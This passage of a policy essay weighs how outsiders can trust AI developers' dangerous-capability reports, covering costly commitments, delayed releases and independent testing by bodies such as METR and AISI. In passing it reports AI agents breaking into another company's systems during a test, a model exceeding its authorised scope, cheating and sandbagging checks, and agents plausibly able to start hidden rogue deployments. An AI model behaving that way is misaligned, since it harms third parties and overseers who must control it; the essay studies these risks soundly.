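GPT-4o and o1 have similar results in the first column but very different ones in the second. If 60% were the highest acceptable score, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, while OpenAI could offer o1 as an online service with good security. If the limit were 80%, all four models might be acceptable, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a warning about its successors. Bowen and colleagues chose these limits only to illustrate the reasoning and do not treat the results as a final judgment of the four models.

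One objection to double reporting is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model can't help build a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second result helps companies and governments prepare for more capable models. A second objection is that a developer might have to create a refusal-free version just for the test, and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict security can manage that risk.

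The first objection is weaker now that the leading companies no longer rely on the claim that their models lack dangerous capabilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* divides their new claim into two parts: extremists can't misuse the model through the company's service, and they can't steal its weights. For the first part, the companies rely on filters that block dangerous answers. Test results with safeguards off now show how much harm those filters have to prevent, and results with safeguards on give some evidence of whether the filters work. Neither shows how hard the weights would be to steal.

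### High scores without an explanation

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman complained mainly that companies published scores without explaining how they drew their conclusions from them. His clearest example was OpenAI's decision to place o3 below the High threshold despite its strong biology scores. In STREAM's worked example, only a score below the human baseline counts as strong evidence against a dangerous ability. By that standard, o3's results did not rule out a dangerous ability, and OpenAI needed other evidence or a stated reason for discounting them.

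The developer may have had a good reason that it did not state. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing the work, and many tests are too short to show whether a model can keep track of a long project.

He found the same problem in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that its models were not dangerous because they couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of those tasks without using the internet, but OpenAI didn't say what percentage would be sufficient. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous. That comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because both models could be above the threshold.

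Stein-Perlman thought companies could easily explain what would change their conclusions, whereas better elicitation and real accountability would take more work. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and that Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests without fully explaining how the results combine. They accept that the science is too young for rigid rules, and suggest developers publish an example of the results that would signal a higher risk and revise it as they learn more.

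He also did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or on their decisions to train and release models, and he didn't really see how they helped governments. If he is right, better reports would mainly help readers understand risks that companies had already decided to take.

The companies' own safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to respond to dangerous results, lend his doubt some support. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" where a company would have to pause development, so outsiders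 can't predict what it will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

OpenAI delayed Astra and limited access to it in 2026, which is evidence against Stein-Perlman's doubt. But that is one case, and it came more than a year after he wrote.

### Public ratings and the reports of 2026

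Far more people will notice a failing grade than will read a long model report. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, with editions in 2023 and 2024, rated how open companies were about their models in general. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers dangerous-capability tests more directly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and had a panel of seven experts grade it.

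In risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The three leaders had documented how they elicited abilities from versions trained not to refuse, and had given models supporting software during tests, which addresses part of the criticism from 2025. The Future of Life Institute's earlier evidence sheet, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, so the doubt about untested checkpoints doesn't apply to those tests. It also records that neither Anthropic nor outside evaluators had tested that model for chemical risks.

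Stein-Perlman's main complaint still largely applied in 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, so the public had little way to know what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. One reviewer also objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test.

Question-and-answer tests have become less useful for showing that the best models are safe. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter off. Both exceeded every human expert score on its fixed question sets, though results were less conclusive on tests that involved carrying out tasks. A developer can no longer cite a below-expert score on such questions as evidence of safety, so it needs stronger evidence, such as a trial that measures how much better novices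 do with the model's help than without it. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship models it graded.

Ratings may also correct an unfair effect of public criticism. Most of the faults found by Stein-Perlman and by Reed and colleagues were in reports by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because those companies had published enough to criticise. Amazon mentioned a little red teaming of its Nova models but shared no results, so critics had almost nothing to examine. If readers notice only the criticism, companies learn to publish less. A low grade for missing information also penalises companies that publish little.

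It is unclear how much companies care about their grades. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, did not answer the institute's survey. Neither change shows that ratings changed a company's behavior.

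### When only the developer can check

Even the most detailed report contains numbers the developer produced itself. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It therefore can't tell a company that tested well from one that convincingly described tests it never ran.

Detail does less to deter lying when outsiders can't check it. They can repeat a public test on a released model, but they usually can't repeat a private test or one run on a version without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly detailed report may not allow outsiders to reproduce every result. Suppose outsiders can check only five of the 20 false figures in the earlier example. The chance that they expose at least one falls from about 33% to about 10%, and lying is worth the risk again. The figures they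 can't check include the scores from tests without safeguards, which are among the most important.

Detailed reporting helps most when a developer has tested honestly but badly. An expert who knows the format, tools and number of attempts can explain why a score is too low, and the developer has little reason to resist an inexpensive correction. But the correction may come late. SecureBio ran its harder virology test on o3 after OpenAI had released the model. OpenAI could still have added safeguards to its online service, but a developer that has published a model's weights usually can't take them back.

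## The case for costly commitments

Readers who can't check a developer's test results can still see whether it postpones a launch, turns away paying customers or publicly promises to stop work if a test goes badly. Supporters of costly commitments trust these sacrifices more than a model report, because a bluffing developer would rather keep the money. By Spence's reasoning, though, a sacrifice is informative only if a developer making a false claim would lose more from the sacrifice than it would gain from the claim.

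### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to keep its word. It sorts them into four kinds. Tying hands and sunk costs come from older research on how states signal to each other, while instalment costs and reducible costs come from Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). A developer could use any of them when reporting on dangerous capabilities.

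| Kind | When the developer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public promise | It announces before testing which score would stop a release |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | It funds a long laboratory trial |
| Instalment costs | Bit by bit in the future | It undertakes to publish a new risk assessment every few months |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some back | It builds an expensive test facility that saves money if it keeps testing |

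A developer that ties its hands with a promise loses nothing at the time, so an insincere developer can make the same promise. Readers should believe the promise only if the developer would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. If a developer would lose 500 by pausing and 50 in reputation by breaking its promise to pause, it will probably break the promise, even if it was sincere when it made it.

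Sunk costs are the same for every developer that pays them, but a laboratory trial is better evidence than an equally expensive advertising campaign because it might produce a bad result that the developer would have to explain or hide. A trial might also be inconclusive. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk, but wrote in February 2026 that the results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

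A developer pays instalment costs over time, so readers can see whether it keeps paying. Anthropic once held back its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product, giving up possible revenue in the meantime. Waiting suggested that Anthropic did not want to start a race, but readers could not infer the results of its danger tests from the delay.

With a reducible cost, how much a developer gets back depends on what it does later. A developer that intends to test all its future models will get years of use from a test facility, so the facility's net cost is lower for that developer than for one that built it for show.

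Quek tested all four kinds in experiments and found that each could make a sender more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when costs were low. He was studying international relations, and CSET cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

Companies also have a reason to want credible signals. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that a company which can't tell whether its rivals are being careful will be less careful itself, for fear of falling behind. If its rivals could prove they were being careful, it could more easily do the same. Brundage wants outsiders to be able to establish, among other things, that a developer's statements about its risk evaluations are complete and accurate. Completeness is harder to establish, since a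 developer can give up a lot to back one true statement and still leave out a worse result. Brundage concedes that a decisive signal may require developers to restrict themselves more than they can accept.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the original wording, which "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

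The pledge had exceptions from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

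Anthropic could also change the standards it had to meet. In May 2025 it narrowed ASL-3, its next level of security, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It first applied ASL-3 to a model that same month. Anthropic said the threats in question did not warrant protection against such insiders. Critics were already publishing posts with titles such as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

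Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit" to doing alone. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it has matched them. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, and by July it had revised the new policy four times.

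Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes the same problem, in which even well-intentioned companies cannot sustain better practices on their own. A commitment works as a signal only if an honest developer can keep it, and Anthropic had concluded that it could not keep this one.

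Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because a finding of danger would have required a damaging pause or slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

In the earlier example of a false all-clear, auditors had to catch only 20% of liars to deter lying. Suppose an honest report would also trigger a pause costing 300. A successful lie is now worth 400 instead of 100, and auditors must catch half of all liars to deter it. The penalty would have to rise from 400 to 1,600 to bring that figure back to 20%. A pledge to pause can therefore make a developer's all-clear less credible, unless someone outside the company checks the tests or the penalty for lying rises too.

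Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected that the company would be unable to show either for a long time, and thought that outsiders would mostly see a lone slowdown as a false alarm. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal and could have pushed others to act. They expect little reaction if Anthropic instead publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and still justifies release. A pause would have shown that Anthropic believed the risk was real, since few companies would stop work over a risk they thought imaginary, but outsiders would still have needed evidence that the belief was correct.

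An insincere developer could have made the original pledge while giving up almost nothing. Karnofsky himself expects that a company which made such a commitment only to look good would abandon it once it clearly began to constrain the company. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before having to honour it, as an insincere company would also have done. But the policy did change Anthropic's behaviour. Karnofsky credits it with defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that the company would not otherwise have achieved. Readers could learn more about Anthropic's sincerity from those defences than from the pledge.

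Anthropic did lose some trust through the withdrawal, Williams and Freund report, though they prefer an honest change of policy to a promise the company would not keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), wants companies to face a much higher bar for changing their rules, especially when an event is pending, and to make some real sacrifices even for rules they have come to think are dumb. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A pledge would be more binding if an independent body could veto changes to it.

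### OpenAI's two decisions on Astra

When OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, it had already given up some time and was about to give up some sales. It had paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and it restarted a large training run only on 28 August 2026. It also restricted Astra's advanced cyber features and warned customers that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action before continuing. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

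OpenAI had another reason to slow down. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the early evidence about Astra, so outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI would have paused over Astra's test results alone.

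A developer with a less dangerous model might have accepted a similar delay. OpenAI published Astra's system card less than four weeks after first warning that the model might be Critical, and some companies would wait that long to be known for building the first Critical model. The flaws that Astra found are better evidence against exaggeration because others can check them.

OpenAI also claimed that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The delay does little to support this claim, because a developer with weak safeguards could have waited just as long. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers have to take both figures on trust. Interruptions to legitimate work are also weak evidence. They show that the safeguards are active, but a crude filter can interrupt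 honest users and still let a skilled attacker through.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for respecting such limits. This decision is harder to explain as publicity than the Critical rating, which advertised a powerful product, because few customers want a model that exceeds its instructions. A developer whose tests had gone well would have had little reason to cancel. But after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI may also have feared the public reaction to another failure. It may also have lost little by cancelling, since it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

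### What readers can infer from a delay

A delayed release suggests that the developer found a problem, because a developer that found nothing would usually release on schedule. An on-time release is much weaker evidence of safety, because developers that missed or hid a danger also release on time.

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 30 are dangerous. Developers discover the danger in ten and delay eight of those. They also delay four safe models for ordinary reasons, such as software bugs. Eight of the 12 delayed models are dangerous, so a delay raises a reader's estimate of the risk from 30% to 67%. Of the 88 models released on time, 22 are dangerous, so an on-time release lowers the estimate only slightly, to 25%.

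Delays would also become less informative if readers treated them as proof that a developer is cautious. A developer whose product was late for other reasons could blame safety tests and gain a reputation for caution without delaying the release any further.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful for public release. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in internal tests, according to The Next Web. Anthropic gave about 50 vetted partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start before other developers' models caught up. It also published a 244-page system card for a model that it did not intend to release to the public, as *The Deferral Trap* (2026) recounts.

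Critics called the warnings marketing. Anthropic had drawn wide attention to a product that few people could use, and its early partners included some of the world's largest technology companies. Outsiders had no easy way to check the main claim. AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* (2026) reports that 99% of the flaws were unpatched, so publishing them would have helped attackers. In Anthropic's favour, the company had given up sales to the general public and, according to AllMind, was donating $100 million in access credits. But credits probably cost a company less than their face value, because it pays only to run its own service.

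The cost of withholding a model depends on what the model would have earned. Suppose a very capable model would earn 100 in its first few months on general release and an ordinary one would earn 20, while a dramatic warning brings either developer publicity worth 50. The developer with the very capable model loses 50 by withholding it, and the developer with the ordinary model gains 30. Withholding therefore costs less for the developer that is bluffing, when a credible signal should cost a bluffer more.

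The bluff hurts the developer only if someone exposes it. Any of the partners using Mythos Preview could have noticed if it had been ordinary, although those that valued their access might have kept quiet. *That Mythos moment* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that governments wanted independent verification. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got early access. It had run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones.

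One of AISI's tests, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview took over the entire network in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete the attack, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* (2026). It also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI called the model a step up over previous frontier models. The gap was much smaller on short, isolated tasks. Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of apprentice-level challenges, a result UC Today described as broadly comparable to those of GPT-5.4 and other leading models.

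These results make it hard to dismiss Anthropic's warning as an invention, but they do not show that the model could defeat good security. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% at the 95% confidence level.

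AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had solved it. In the same report, AISI said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first Mythos Preview result. GPT-5.5's result supports Anthropic's warning that other developers would soon have similar abilities, but it makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional than the publicity suggested.

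AISI's tests cannot reveal Anthropic's motives, and a company may publish a true warning because it is good for business. Readers who only want to know what the model can do don't need to know those motives. They can rely on AISI's results, which are much better evidence of the model's capabilities than the revenue Anthropic gave up.

A developer that reports no danger makes no equivalent sacrifice. It wants to release its model, and so does a developer that is hiding a bad result. To make its report credible, it has to commit to something that would hurt mainly developers whose reports are false. It could offer a large reward to anyone who gets the model to show an ability the developer says it lacks, which would cost little if the report were true. Anthropic already runs a bounty programme with hundreds of participants, but they look for weaknesses in its systems rather than undiscovered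 abilities. An open contest to get a model's help with a biological weapon would be reckless, because a winning entry would itself be dangerous. To test for abilities that dangerous, the developer would have to let trusted outsiders search for them, either before release or from inside the company.

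## The case for outside testing before release

Supporters of outside testing want independent evaluators to run dangerous-capability tests before a model's release, or to repeat the developer's own, because a developer can invent its own scores but not someone else's. Companies largely accept the principle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and can add independence and expertise.

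An evaluator can deter lying by repeating only some of the tests. Suppose a developer publishes 20 scores, one of them false, and an evaluator repeats five of the tests, chosen at random. The chance that the false score is among the five is 25%, which is above the 20% chance of detection at which lying no longer benefited the developer in the earlier example of a false all-clear. With two false scores, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 45%.

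Outside testing works only if the evaluator picks the tests, has enough access to repeat them and can publish results that differ from the developer's. In practice, AI companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

Outsiders can also find dangers that an honest developer missed. NPR reports that they bring specialist knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), SecureBio tested for biological risks, Pattern Labs for attacks on computer networks, METR for sabotage and the ability to automate AI research, and Apollo Research for deception.

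### What each level of access lets an evaluator check

Charnock and colleagues rank evaluators' access from black-box, where the evaluator sees only the model's answers, to white-box, where the evaluator can study the model's internal workings. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

An evaluator with access only to the public interface can send requests and read the answers, as any customer can. The evaluator can check whether the released model reaches the published scores and refuses dangerous requests, but cannot measure what the model could do without its safeguards. The evaluator also has to trust that the service is running the model the developer named.

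A version of the model without safeguards lets evaluators check scores for underlying ability. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside biology and cybersecurity testers tried GPT-5 with and without its safeguards. OpenAI also gave biology experts a version that answers any request. The experts worked through their own scenarios and rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

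Some evaluators can also read a model's raw reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This helps them check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a broken tool or deliberate underperformance. Before GPT-5's release, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and also uncovered many cases in which the model had cheated on tasks.

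Evaluators can fine-tune a model, or train it further, to find out whether a low score would rise. This helps check the developer's claim about how hard its testers tried. It matters most when the developer will publish the model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before releasing their weights in 2025 by training them to be as dangerous as it could. Few outsiders have the equipment to do this training, so OpenAI instead asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. It changed its procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. The reviewers could identify weak methods, but they still depended on OpenAI's own scores.

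Internal documents can show results the developer didn't publish, which outside testing can't reveal. They can also show which checkpoint the developer tested and how it reached its conclusion. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions from METR, and the answers made METR more confident that METR's own results weren't misleading. But an evaluator has to take the developer's word for such answers unless it can compare them with records or question staff.

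### From joint government tests to reviews of risk reports

In 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They tested its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, as well as its safeguards. They published the results that November alongside scores for earlier models, so readers had figures that Anthropic had not produced. The institutes cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

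In its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 on 16 April 2025, METR also wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have raised the scores. A hurried evaluator can still prove that a model has an ability, but its failure to find one is weaker evidence that the ability is absent. If each day of testing had a 10% chance of uncovering a hidden ability, five days would uncover it 41% of the time and 20 days 88% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testers still lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

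OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published their findings that August. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. The tests mainly covered the models' behavior, such as whether they flattered users, made up facts or cooperated with misuse, so they provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities. The exercise did show that rivals could agree to examine each other's models. A rival has the skill, the computing power and a commercial reason to look for faults, but it may also exaggerate them, or go easy on a company that will be testing its models next.

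Evaluators can sometimes test a model without the developer's permission. METR lists its studies of models from DeepSeek and Qwen as having had "no company involvement". Those companies publish their models' weights, so METR could run the tests itself. But evaluators can only do this after release, when everyone else can download the model too.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments, publishing its opinions in October 2025 and in March and May 2026. The first two reviews covered the risk that a model would sabotage the work of the people using it, and the third covered the automation of AI research. In the October review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Such a review tests the last claim in a model report, which is the conclusion the developer draws from the scores. Repeating o3's biology tests, by contrast,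 would have confirmed that the model did well but would not have explained why OpenAI still placed it below the High threshold.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, covered companies rather than a single product. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how staff used the models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission.

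METR separately assessed what the agents could do, whether they would try to cause harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. To judge ability, it used six sets of benchmark tasks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of the work that agents already did. To judge whether agents would try to cause harm, it studied publicly reported incidents, incidents that companies had disclosed privately, and cheating in its own tests. To judge the safeguards, it examined how the companies monitored their agents.

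METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected larger and more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It said its broad access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

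To protect private information, METR wrote a confidential report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages on the industry, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR. The companies could approve which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, METR explained in posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

This arrangement gave companies a reason to share more than they would have published themselves, but readers can't see all the evidence behind the conclusions or know how much a company held back. The companies did let METR publish an uncomfortable finding about their own agents, which is some evidence that they did not use their approval to suppress bad news. But because participation was voluntary, readers can't tell whether a company stayed out because it feared the result or for some harmless reason, as in Dye's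 model of silent managers.

### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a credible finding may change little if the developer can ignore it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to such findings. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

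Casper and colleagues then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might count as safety hazards under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They found no adequate public response to 154 of them (86%). A response counted as adequate only if the company described a specific and proportionate step, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a limit on access, and publicly attributed it to the finding.

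A company that fixed a problem without saying so, or without crediting the evaluator, therefore counted as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The study can't show how many were quietly fixed. It also covers evaluations in general, including tests of models already on the market, so the 86% is not a failure rate for testing before release. A developer may fix a fault found in testing before release, and the public may never hear of it.

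When developers fix a model without saying so, readers can't tell whether it was repaired or neglected. Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on government policy, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

### What government institutes test and publish

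Government testers can get deep access to a model without depending on its developer for funding. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to testing, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

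The public now learns very little from this work. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Internal testing continued. By 8 November, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still wasn't publishing assessments and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the change to bring it more influence and money.

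The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secret tests can still inform the government's decisions. But a developer's statement that the US government has tested its model gives outsiders only weak evidence of safety, because they don't know the result or the standard the government applied.

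Britain's AISI still publishes test results. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of tests in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI also publishes results for named models, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

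AISI depends on voluntary agreements with American companies for access to their models, and that access faltered in September 2026. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release, although US bodies had access to the model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

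NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the US government reversed its policy in October. By then, AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any such outcome will last. Since politics can decide who gets access, a missing AISI result doesn't show that a developer feared the test.

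### What a test at release can miss

Critics object that pre-release testing often examines the wrong thing at the wrong time. An evaluator may spend a few weeks with a nearly finished model after the developer's staff have used it and its predecessors for months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. A safety check tied to a product launch could have come too late.

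A developer may also keep its most capable models to itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's later study of Anthropic attributed much of the company's faster progress to AI, including unreleased models. A test of the next product might not cover those models. METR considers regular assessments of whole companies much more promising than such tests, at least for the risk that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

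Defenders of narrow tests reply that such tests are easier to repeat and compare. In an example from December 2026, AISI set three OpenAI models the same goal of gaining control of part of Zero Energy, its simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Readers can see the change between models without trusting anyone's overall judgement of OpenAI.

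The result is a limited guide to attacks on real companies because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no human defenders responded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the network's setup also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. If all three models had the same advantage, the mistake affects the comparison between them less than it affects claims about real networks.

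Broader assessments are harder to repeat because they rely on interviews, internal records and the evaluator's judgement. In METR's study of Anthropic, the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders could not redo the analysis. Narrow tests, however, are comparable only if evaluators keep the conditions the same. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) stresses that results depend on the test setup as well as on the model. Tests also become less informative as models improve. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, but two have now solved it every time they finished, so the test can compare their attacking ability only by time and cost.

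Evaluators could run the same test every few months on a company's best internal model, without waiting for a launch, and publish the scores. That would answer the objection about timing, but it wouldn't show how staff use the model or what they have allowed it to control. CAISI already tests unreleased models but keeps the results secret.

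## The case for evaluators inside the company

An outside tester can repeat only the tests that a developer has published. Suppose a developer ran ten danger tests and published only the seven with reassuring results. An outsider who repeated all seven would confirm every score and never learn of the other three. Someone inside the company who drew five of the ten at random from its records would have a 92% chance of finding at least one unpublished result. That person could begin to check the developer's statement that it has reported everything it knows, on which Milgrom's argument depends. A developer could still keep a test out of its records, so the evaluator would also need to talk to the staff who ran the tests.

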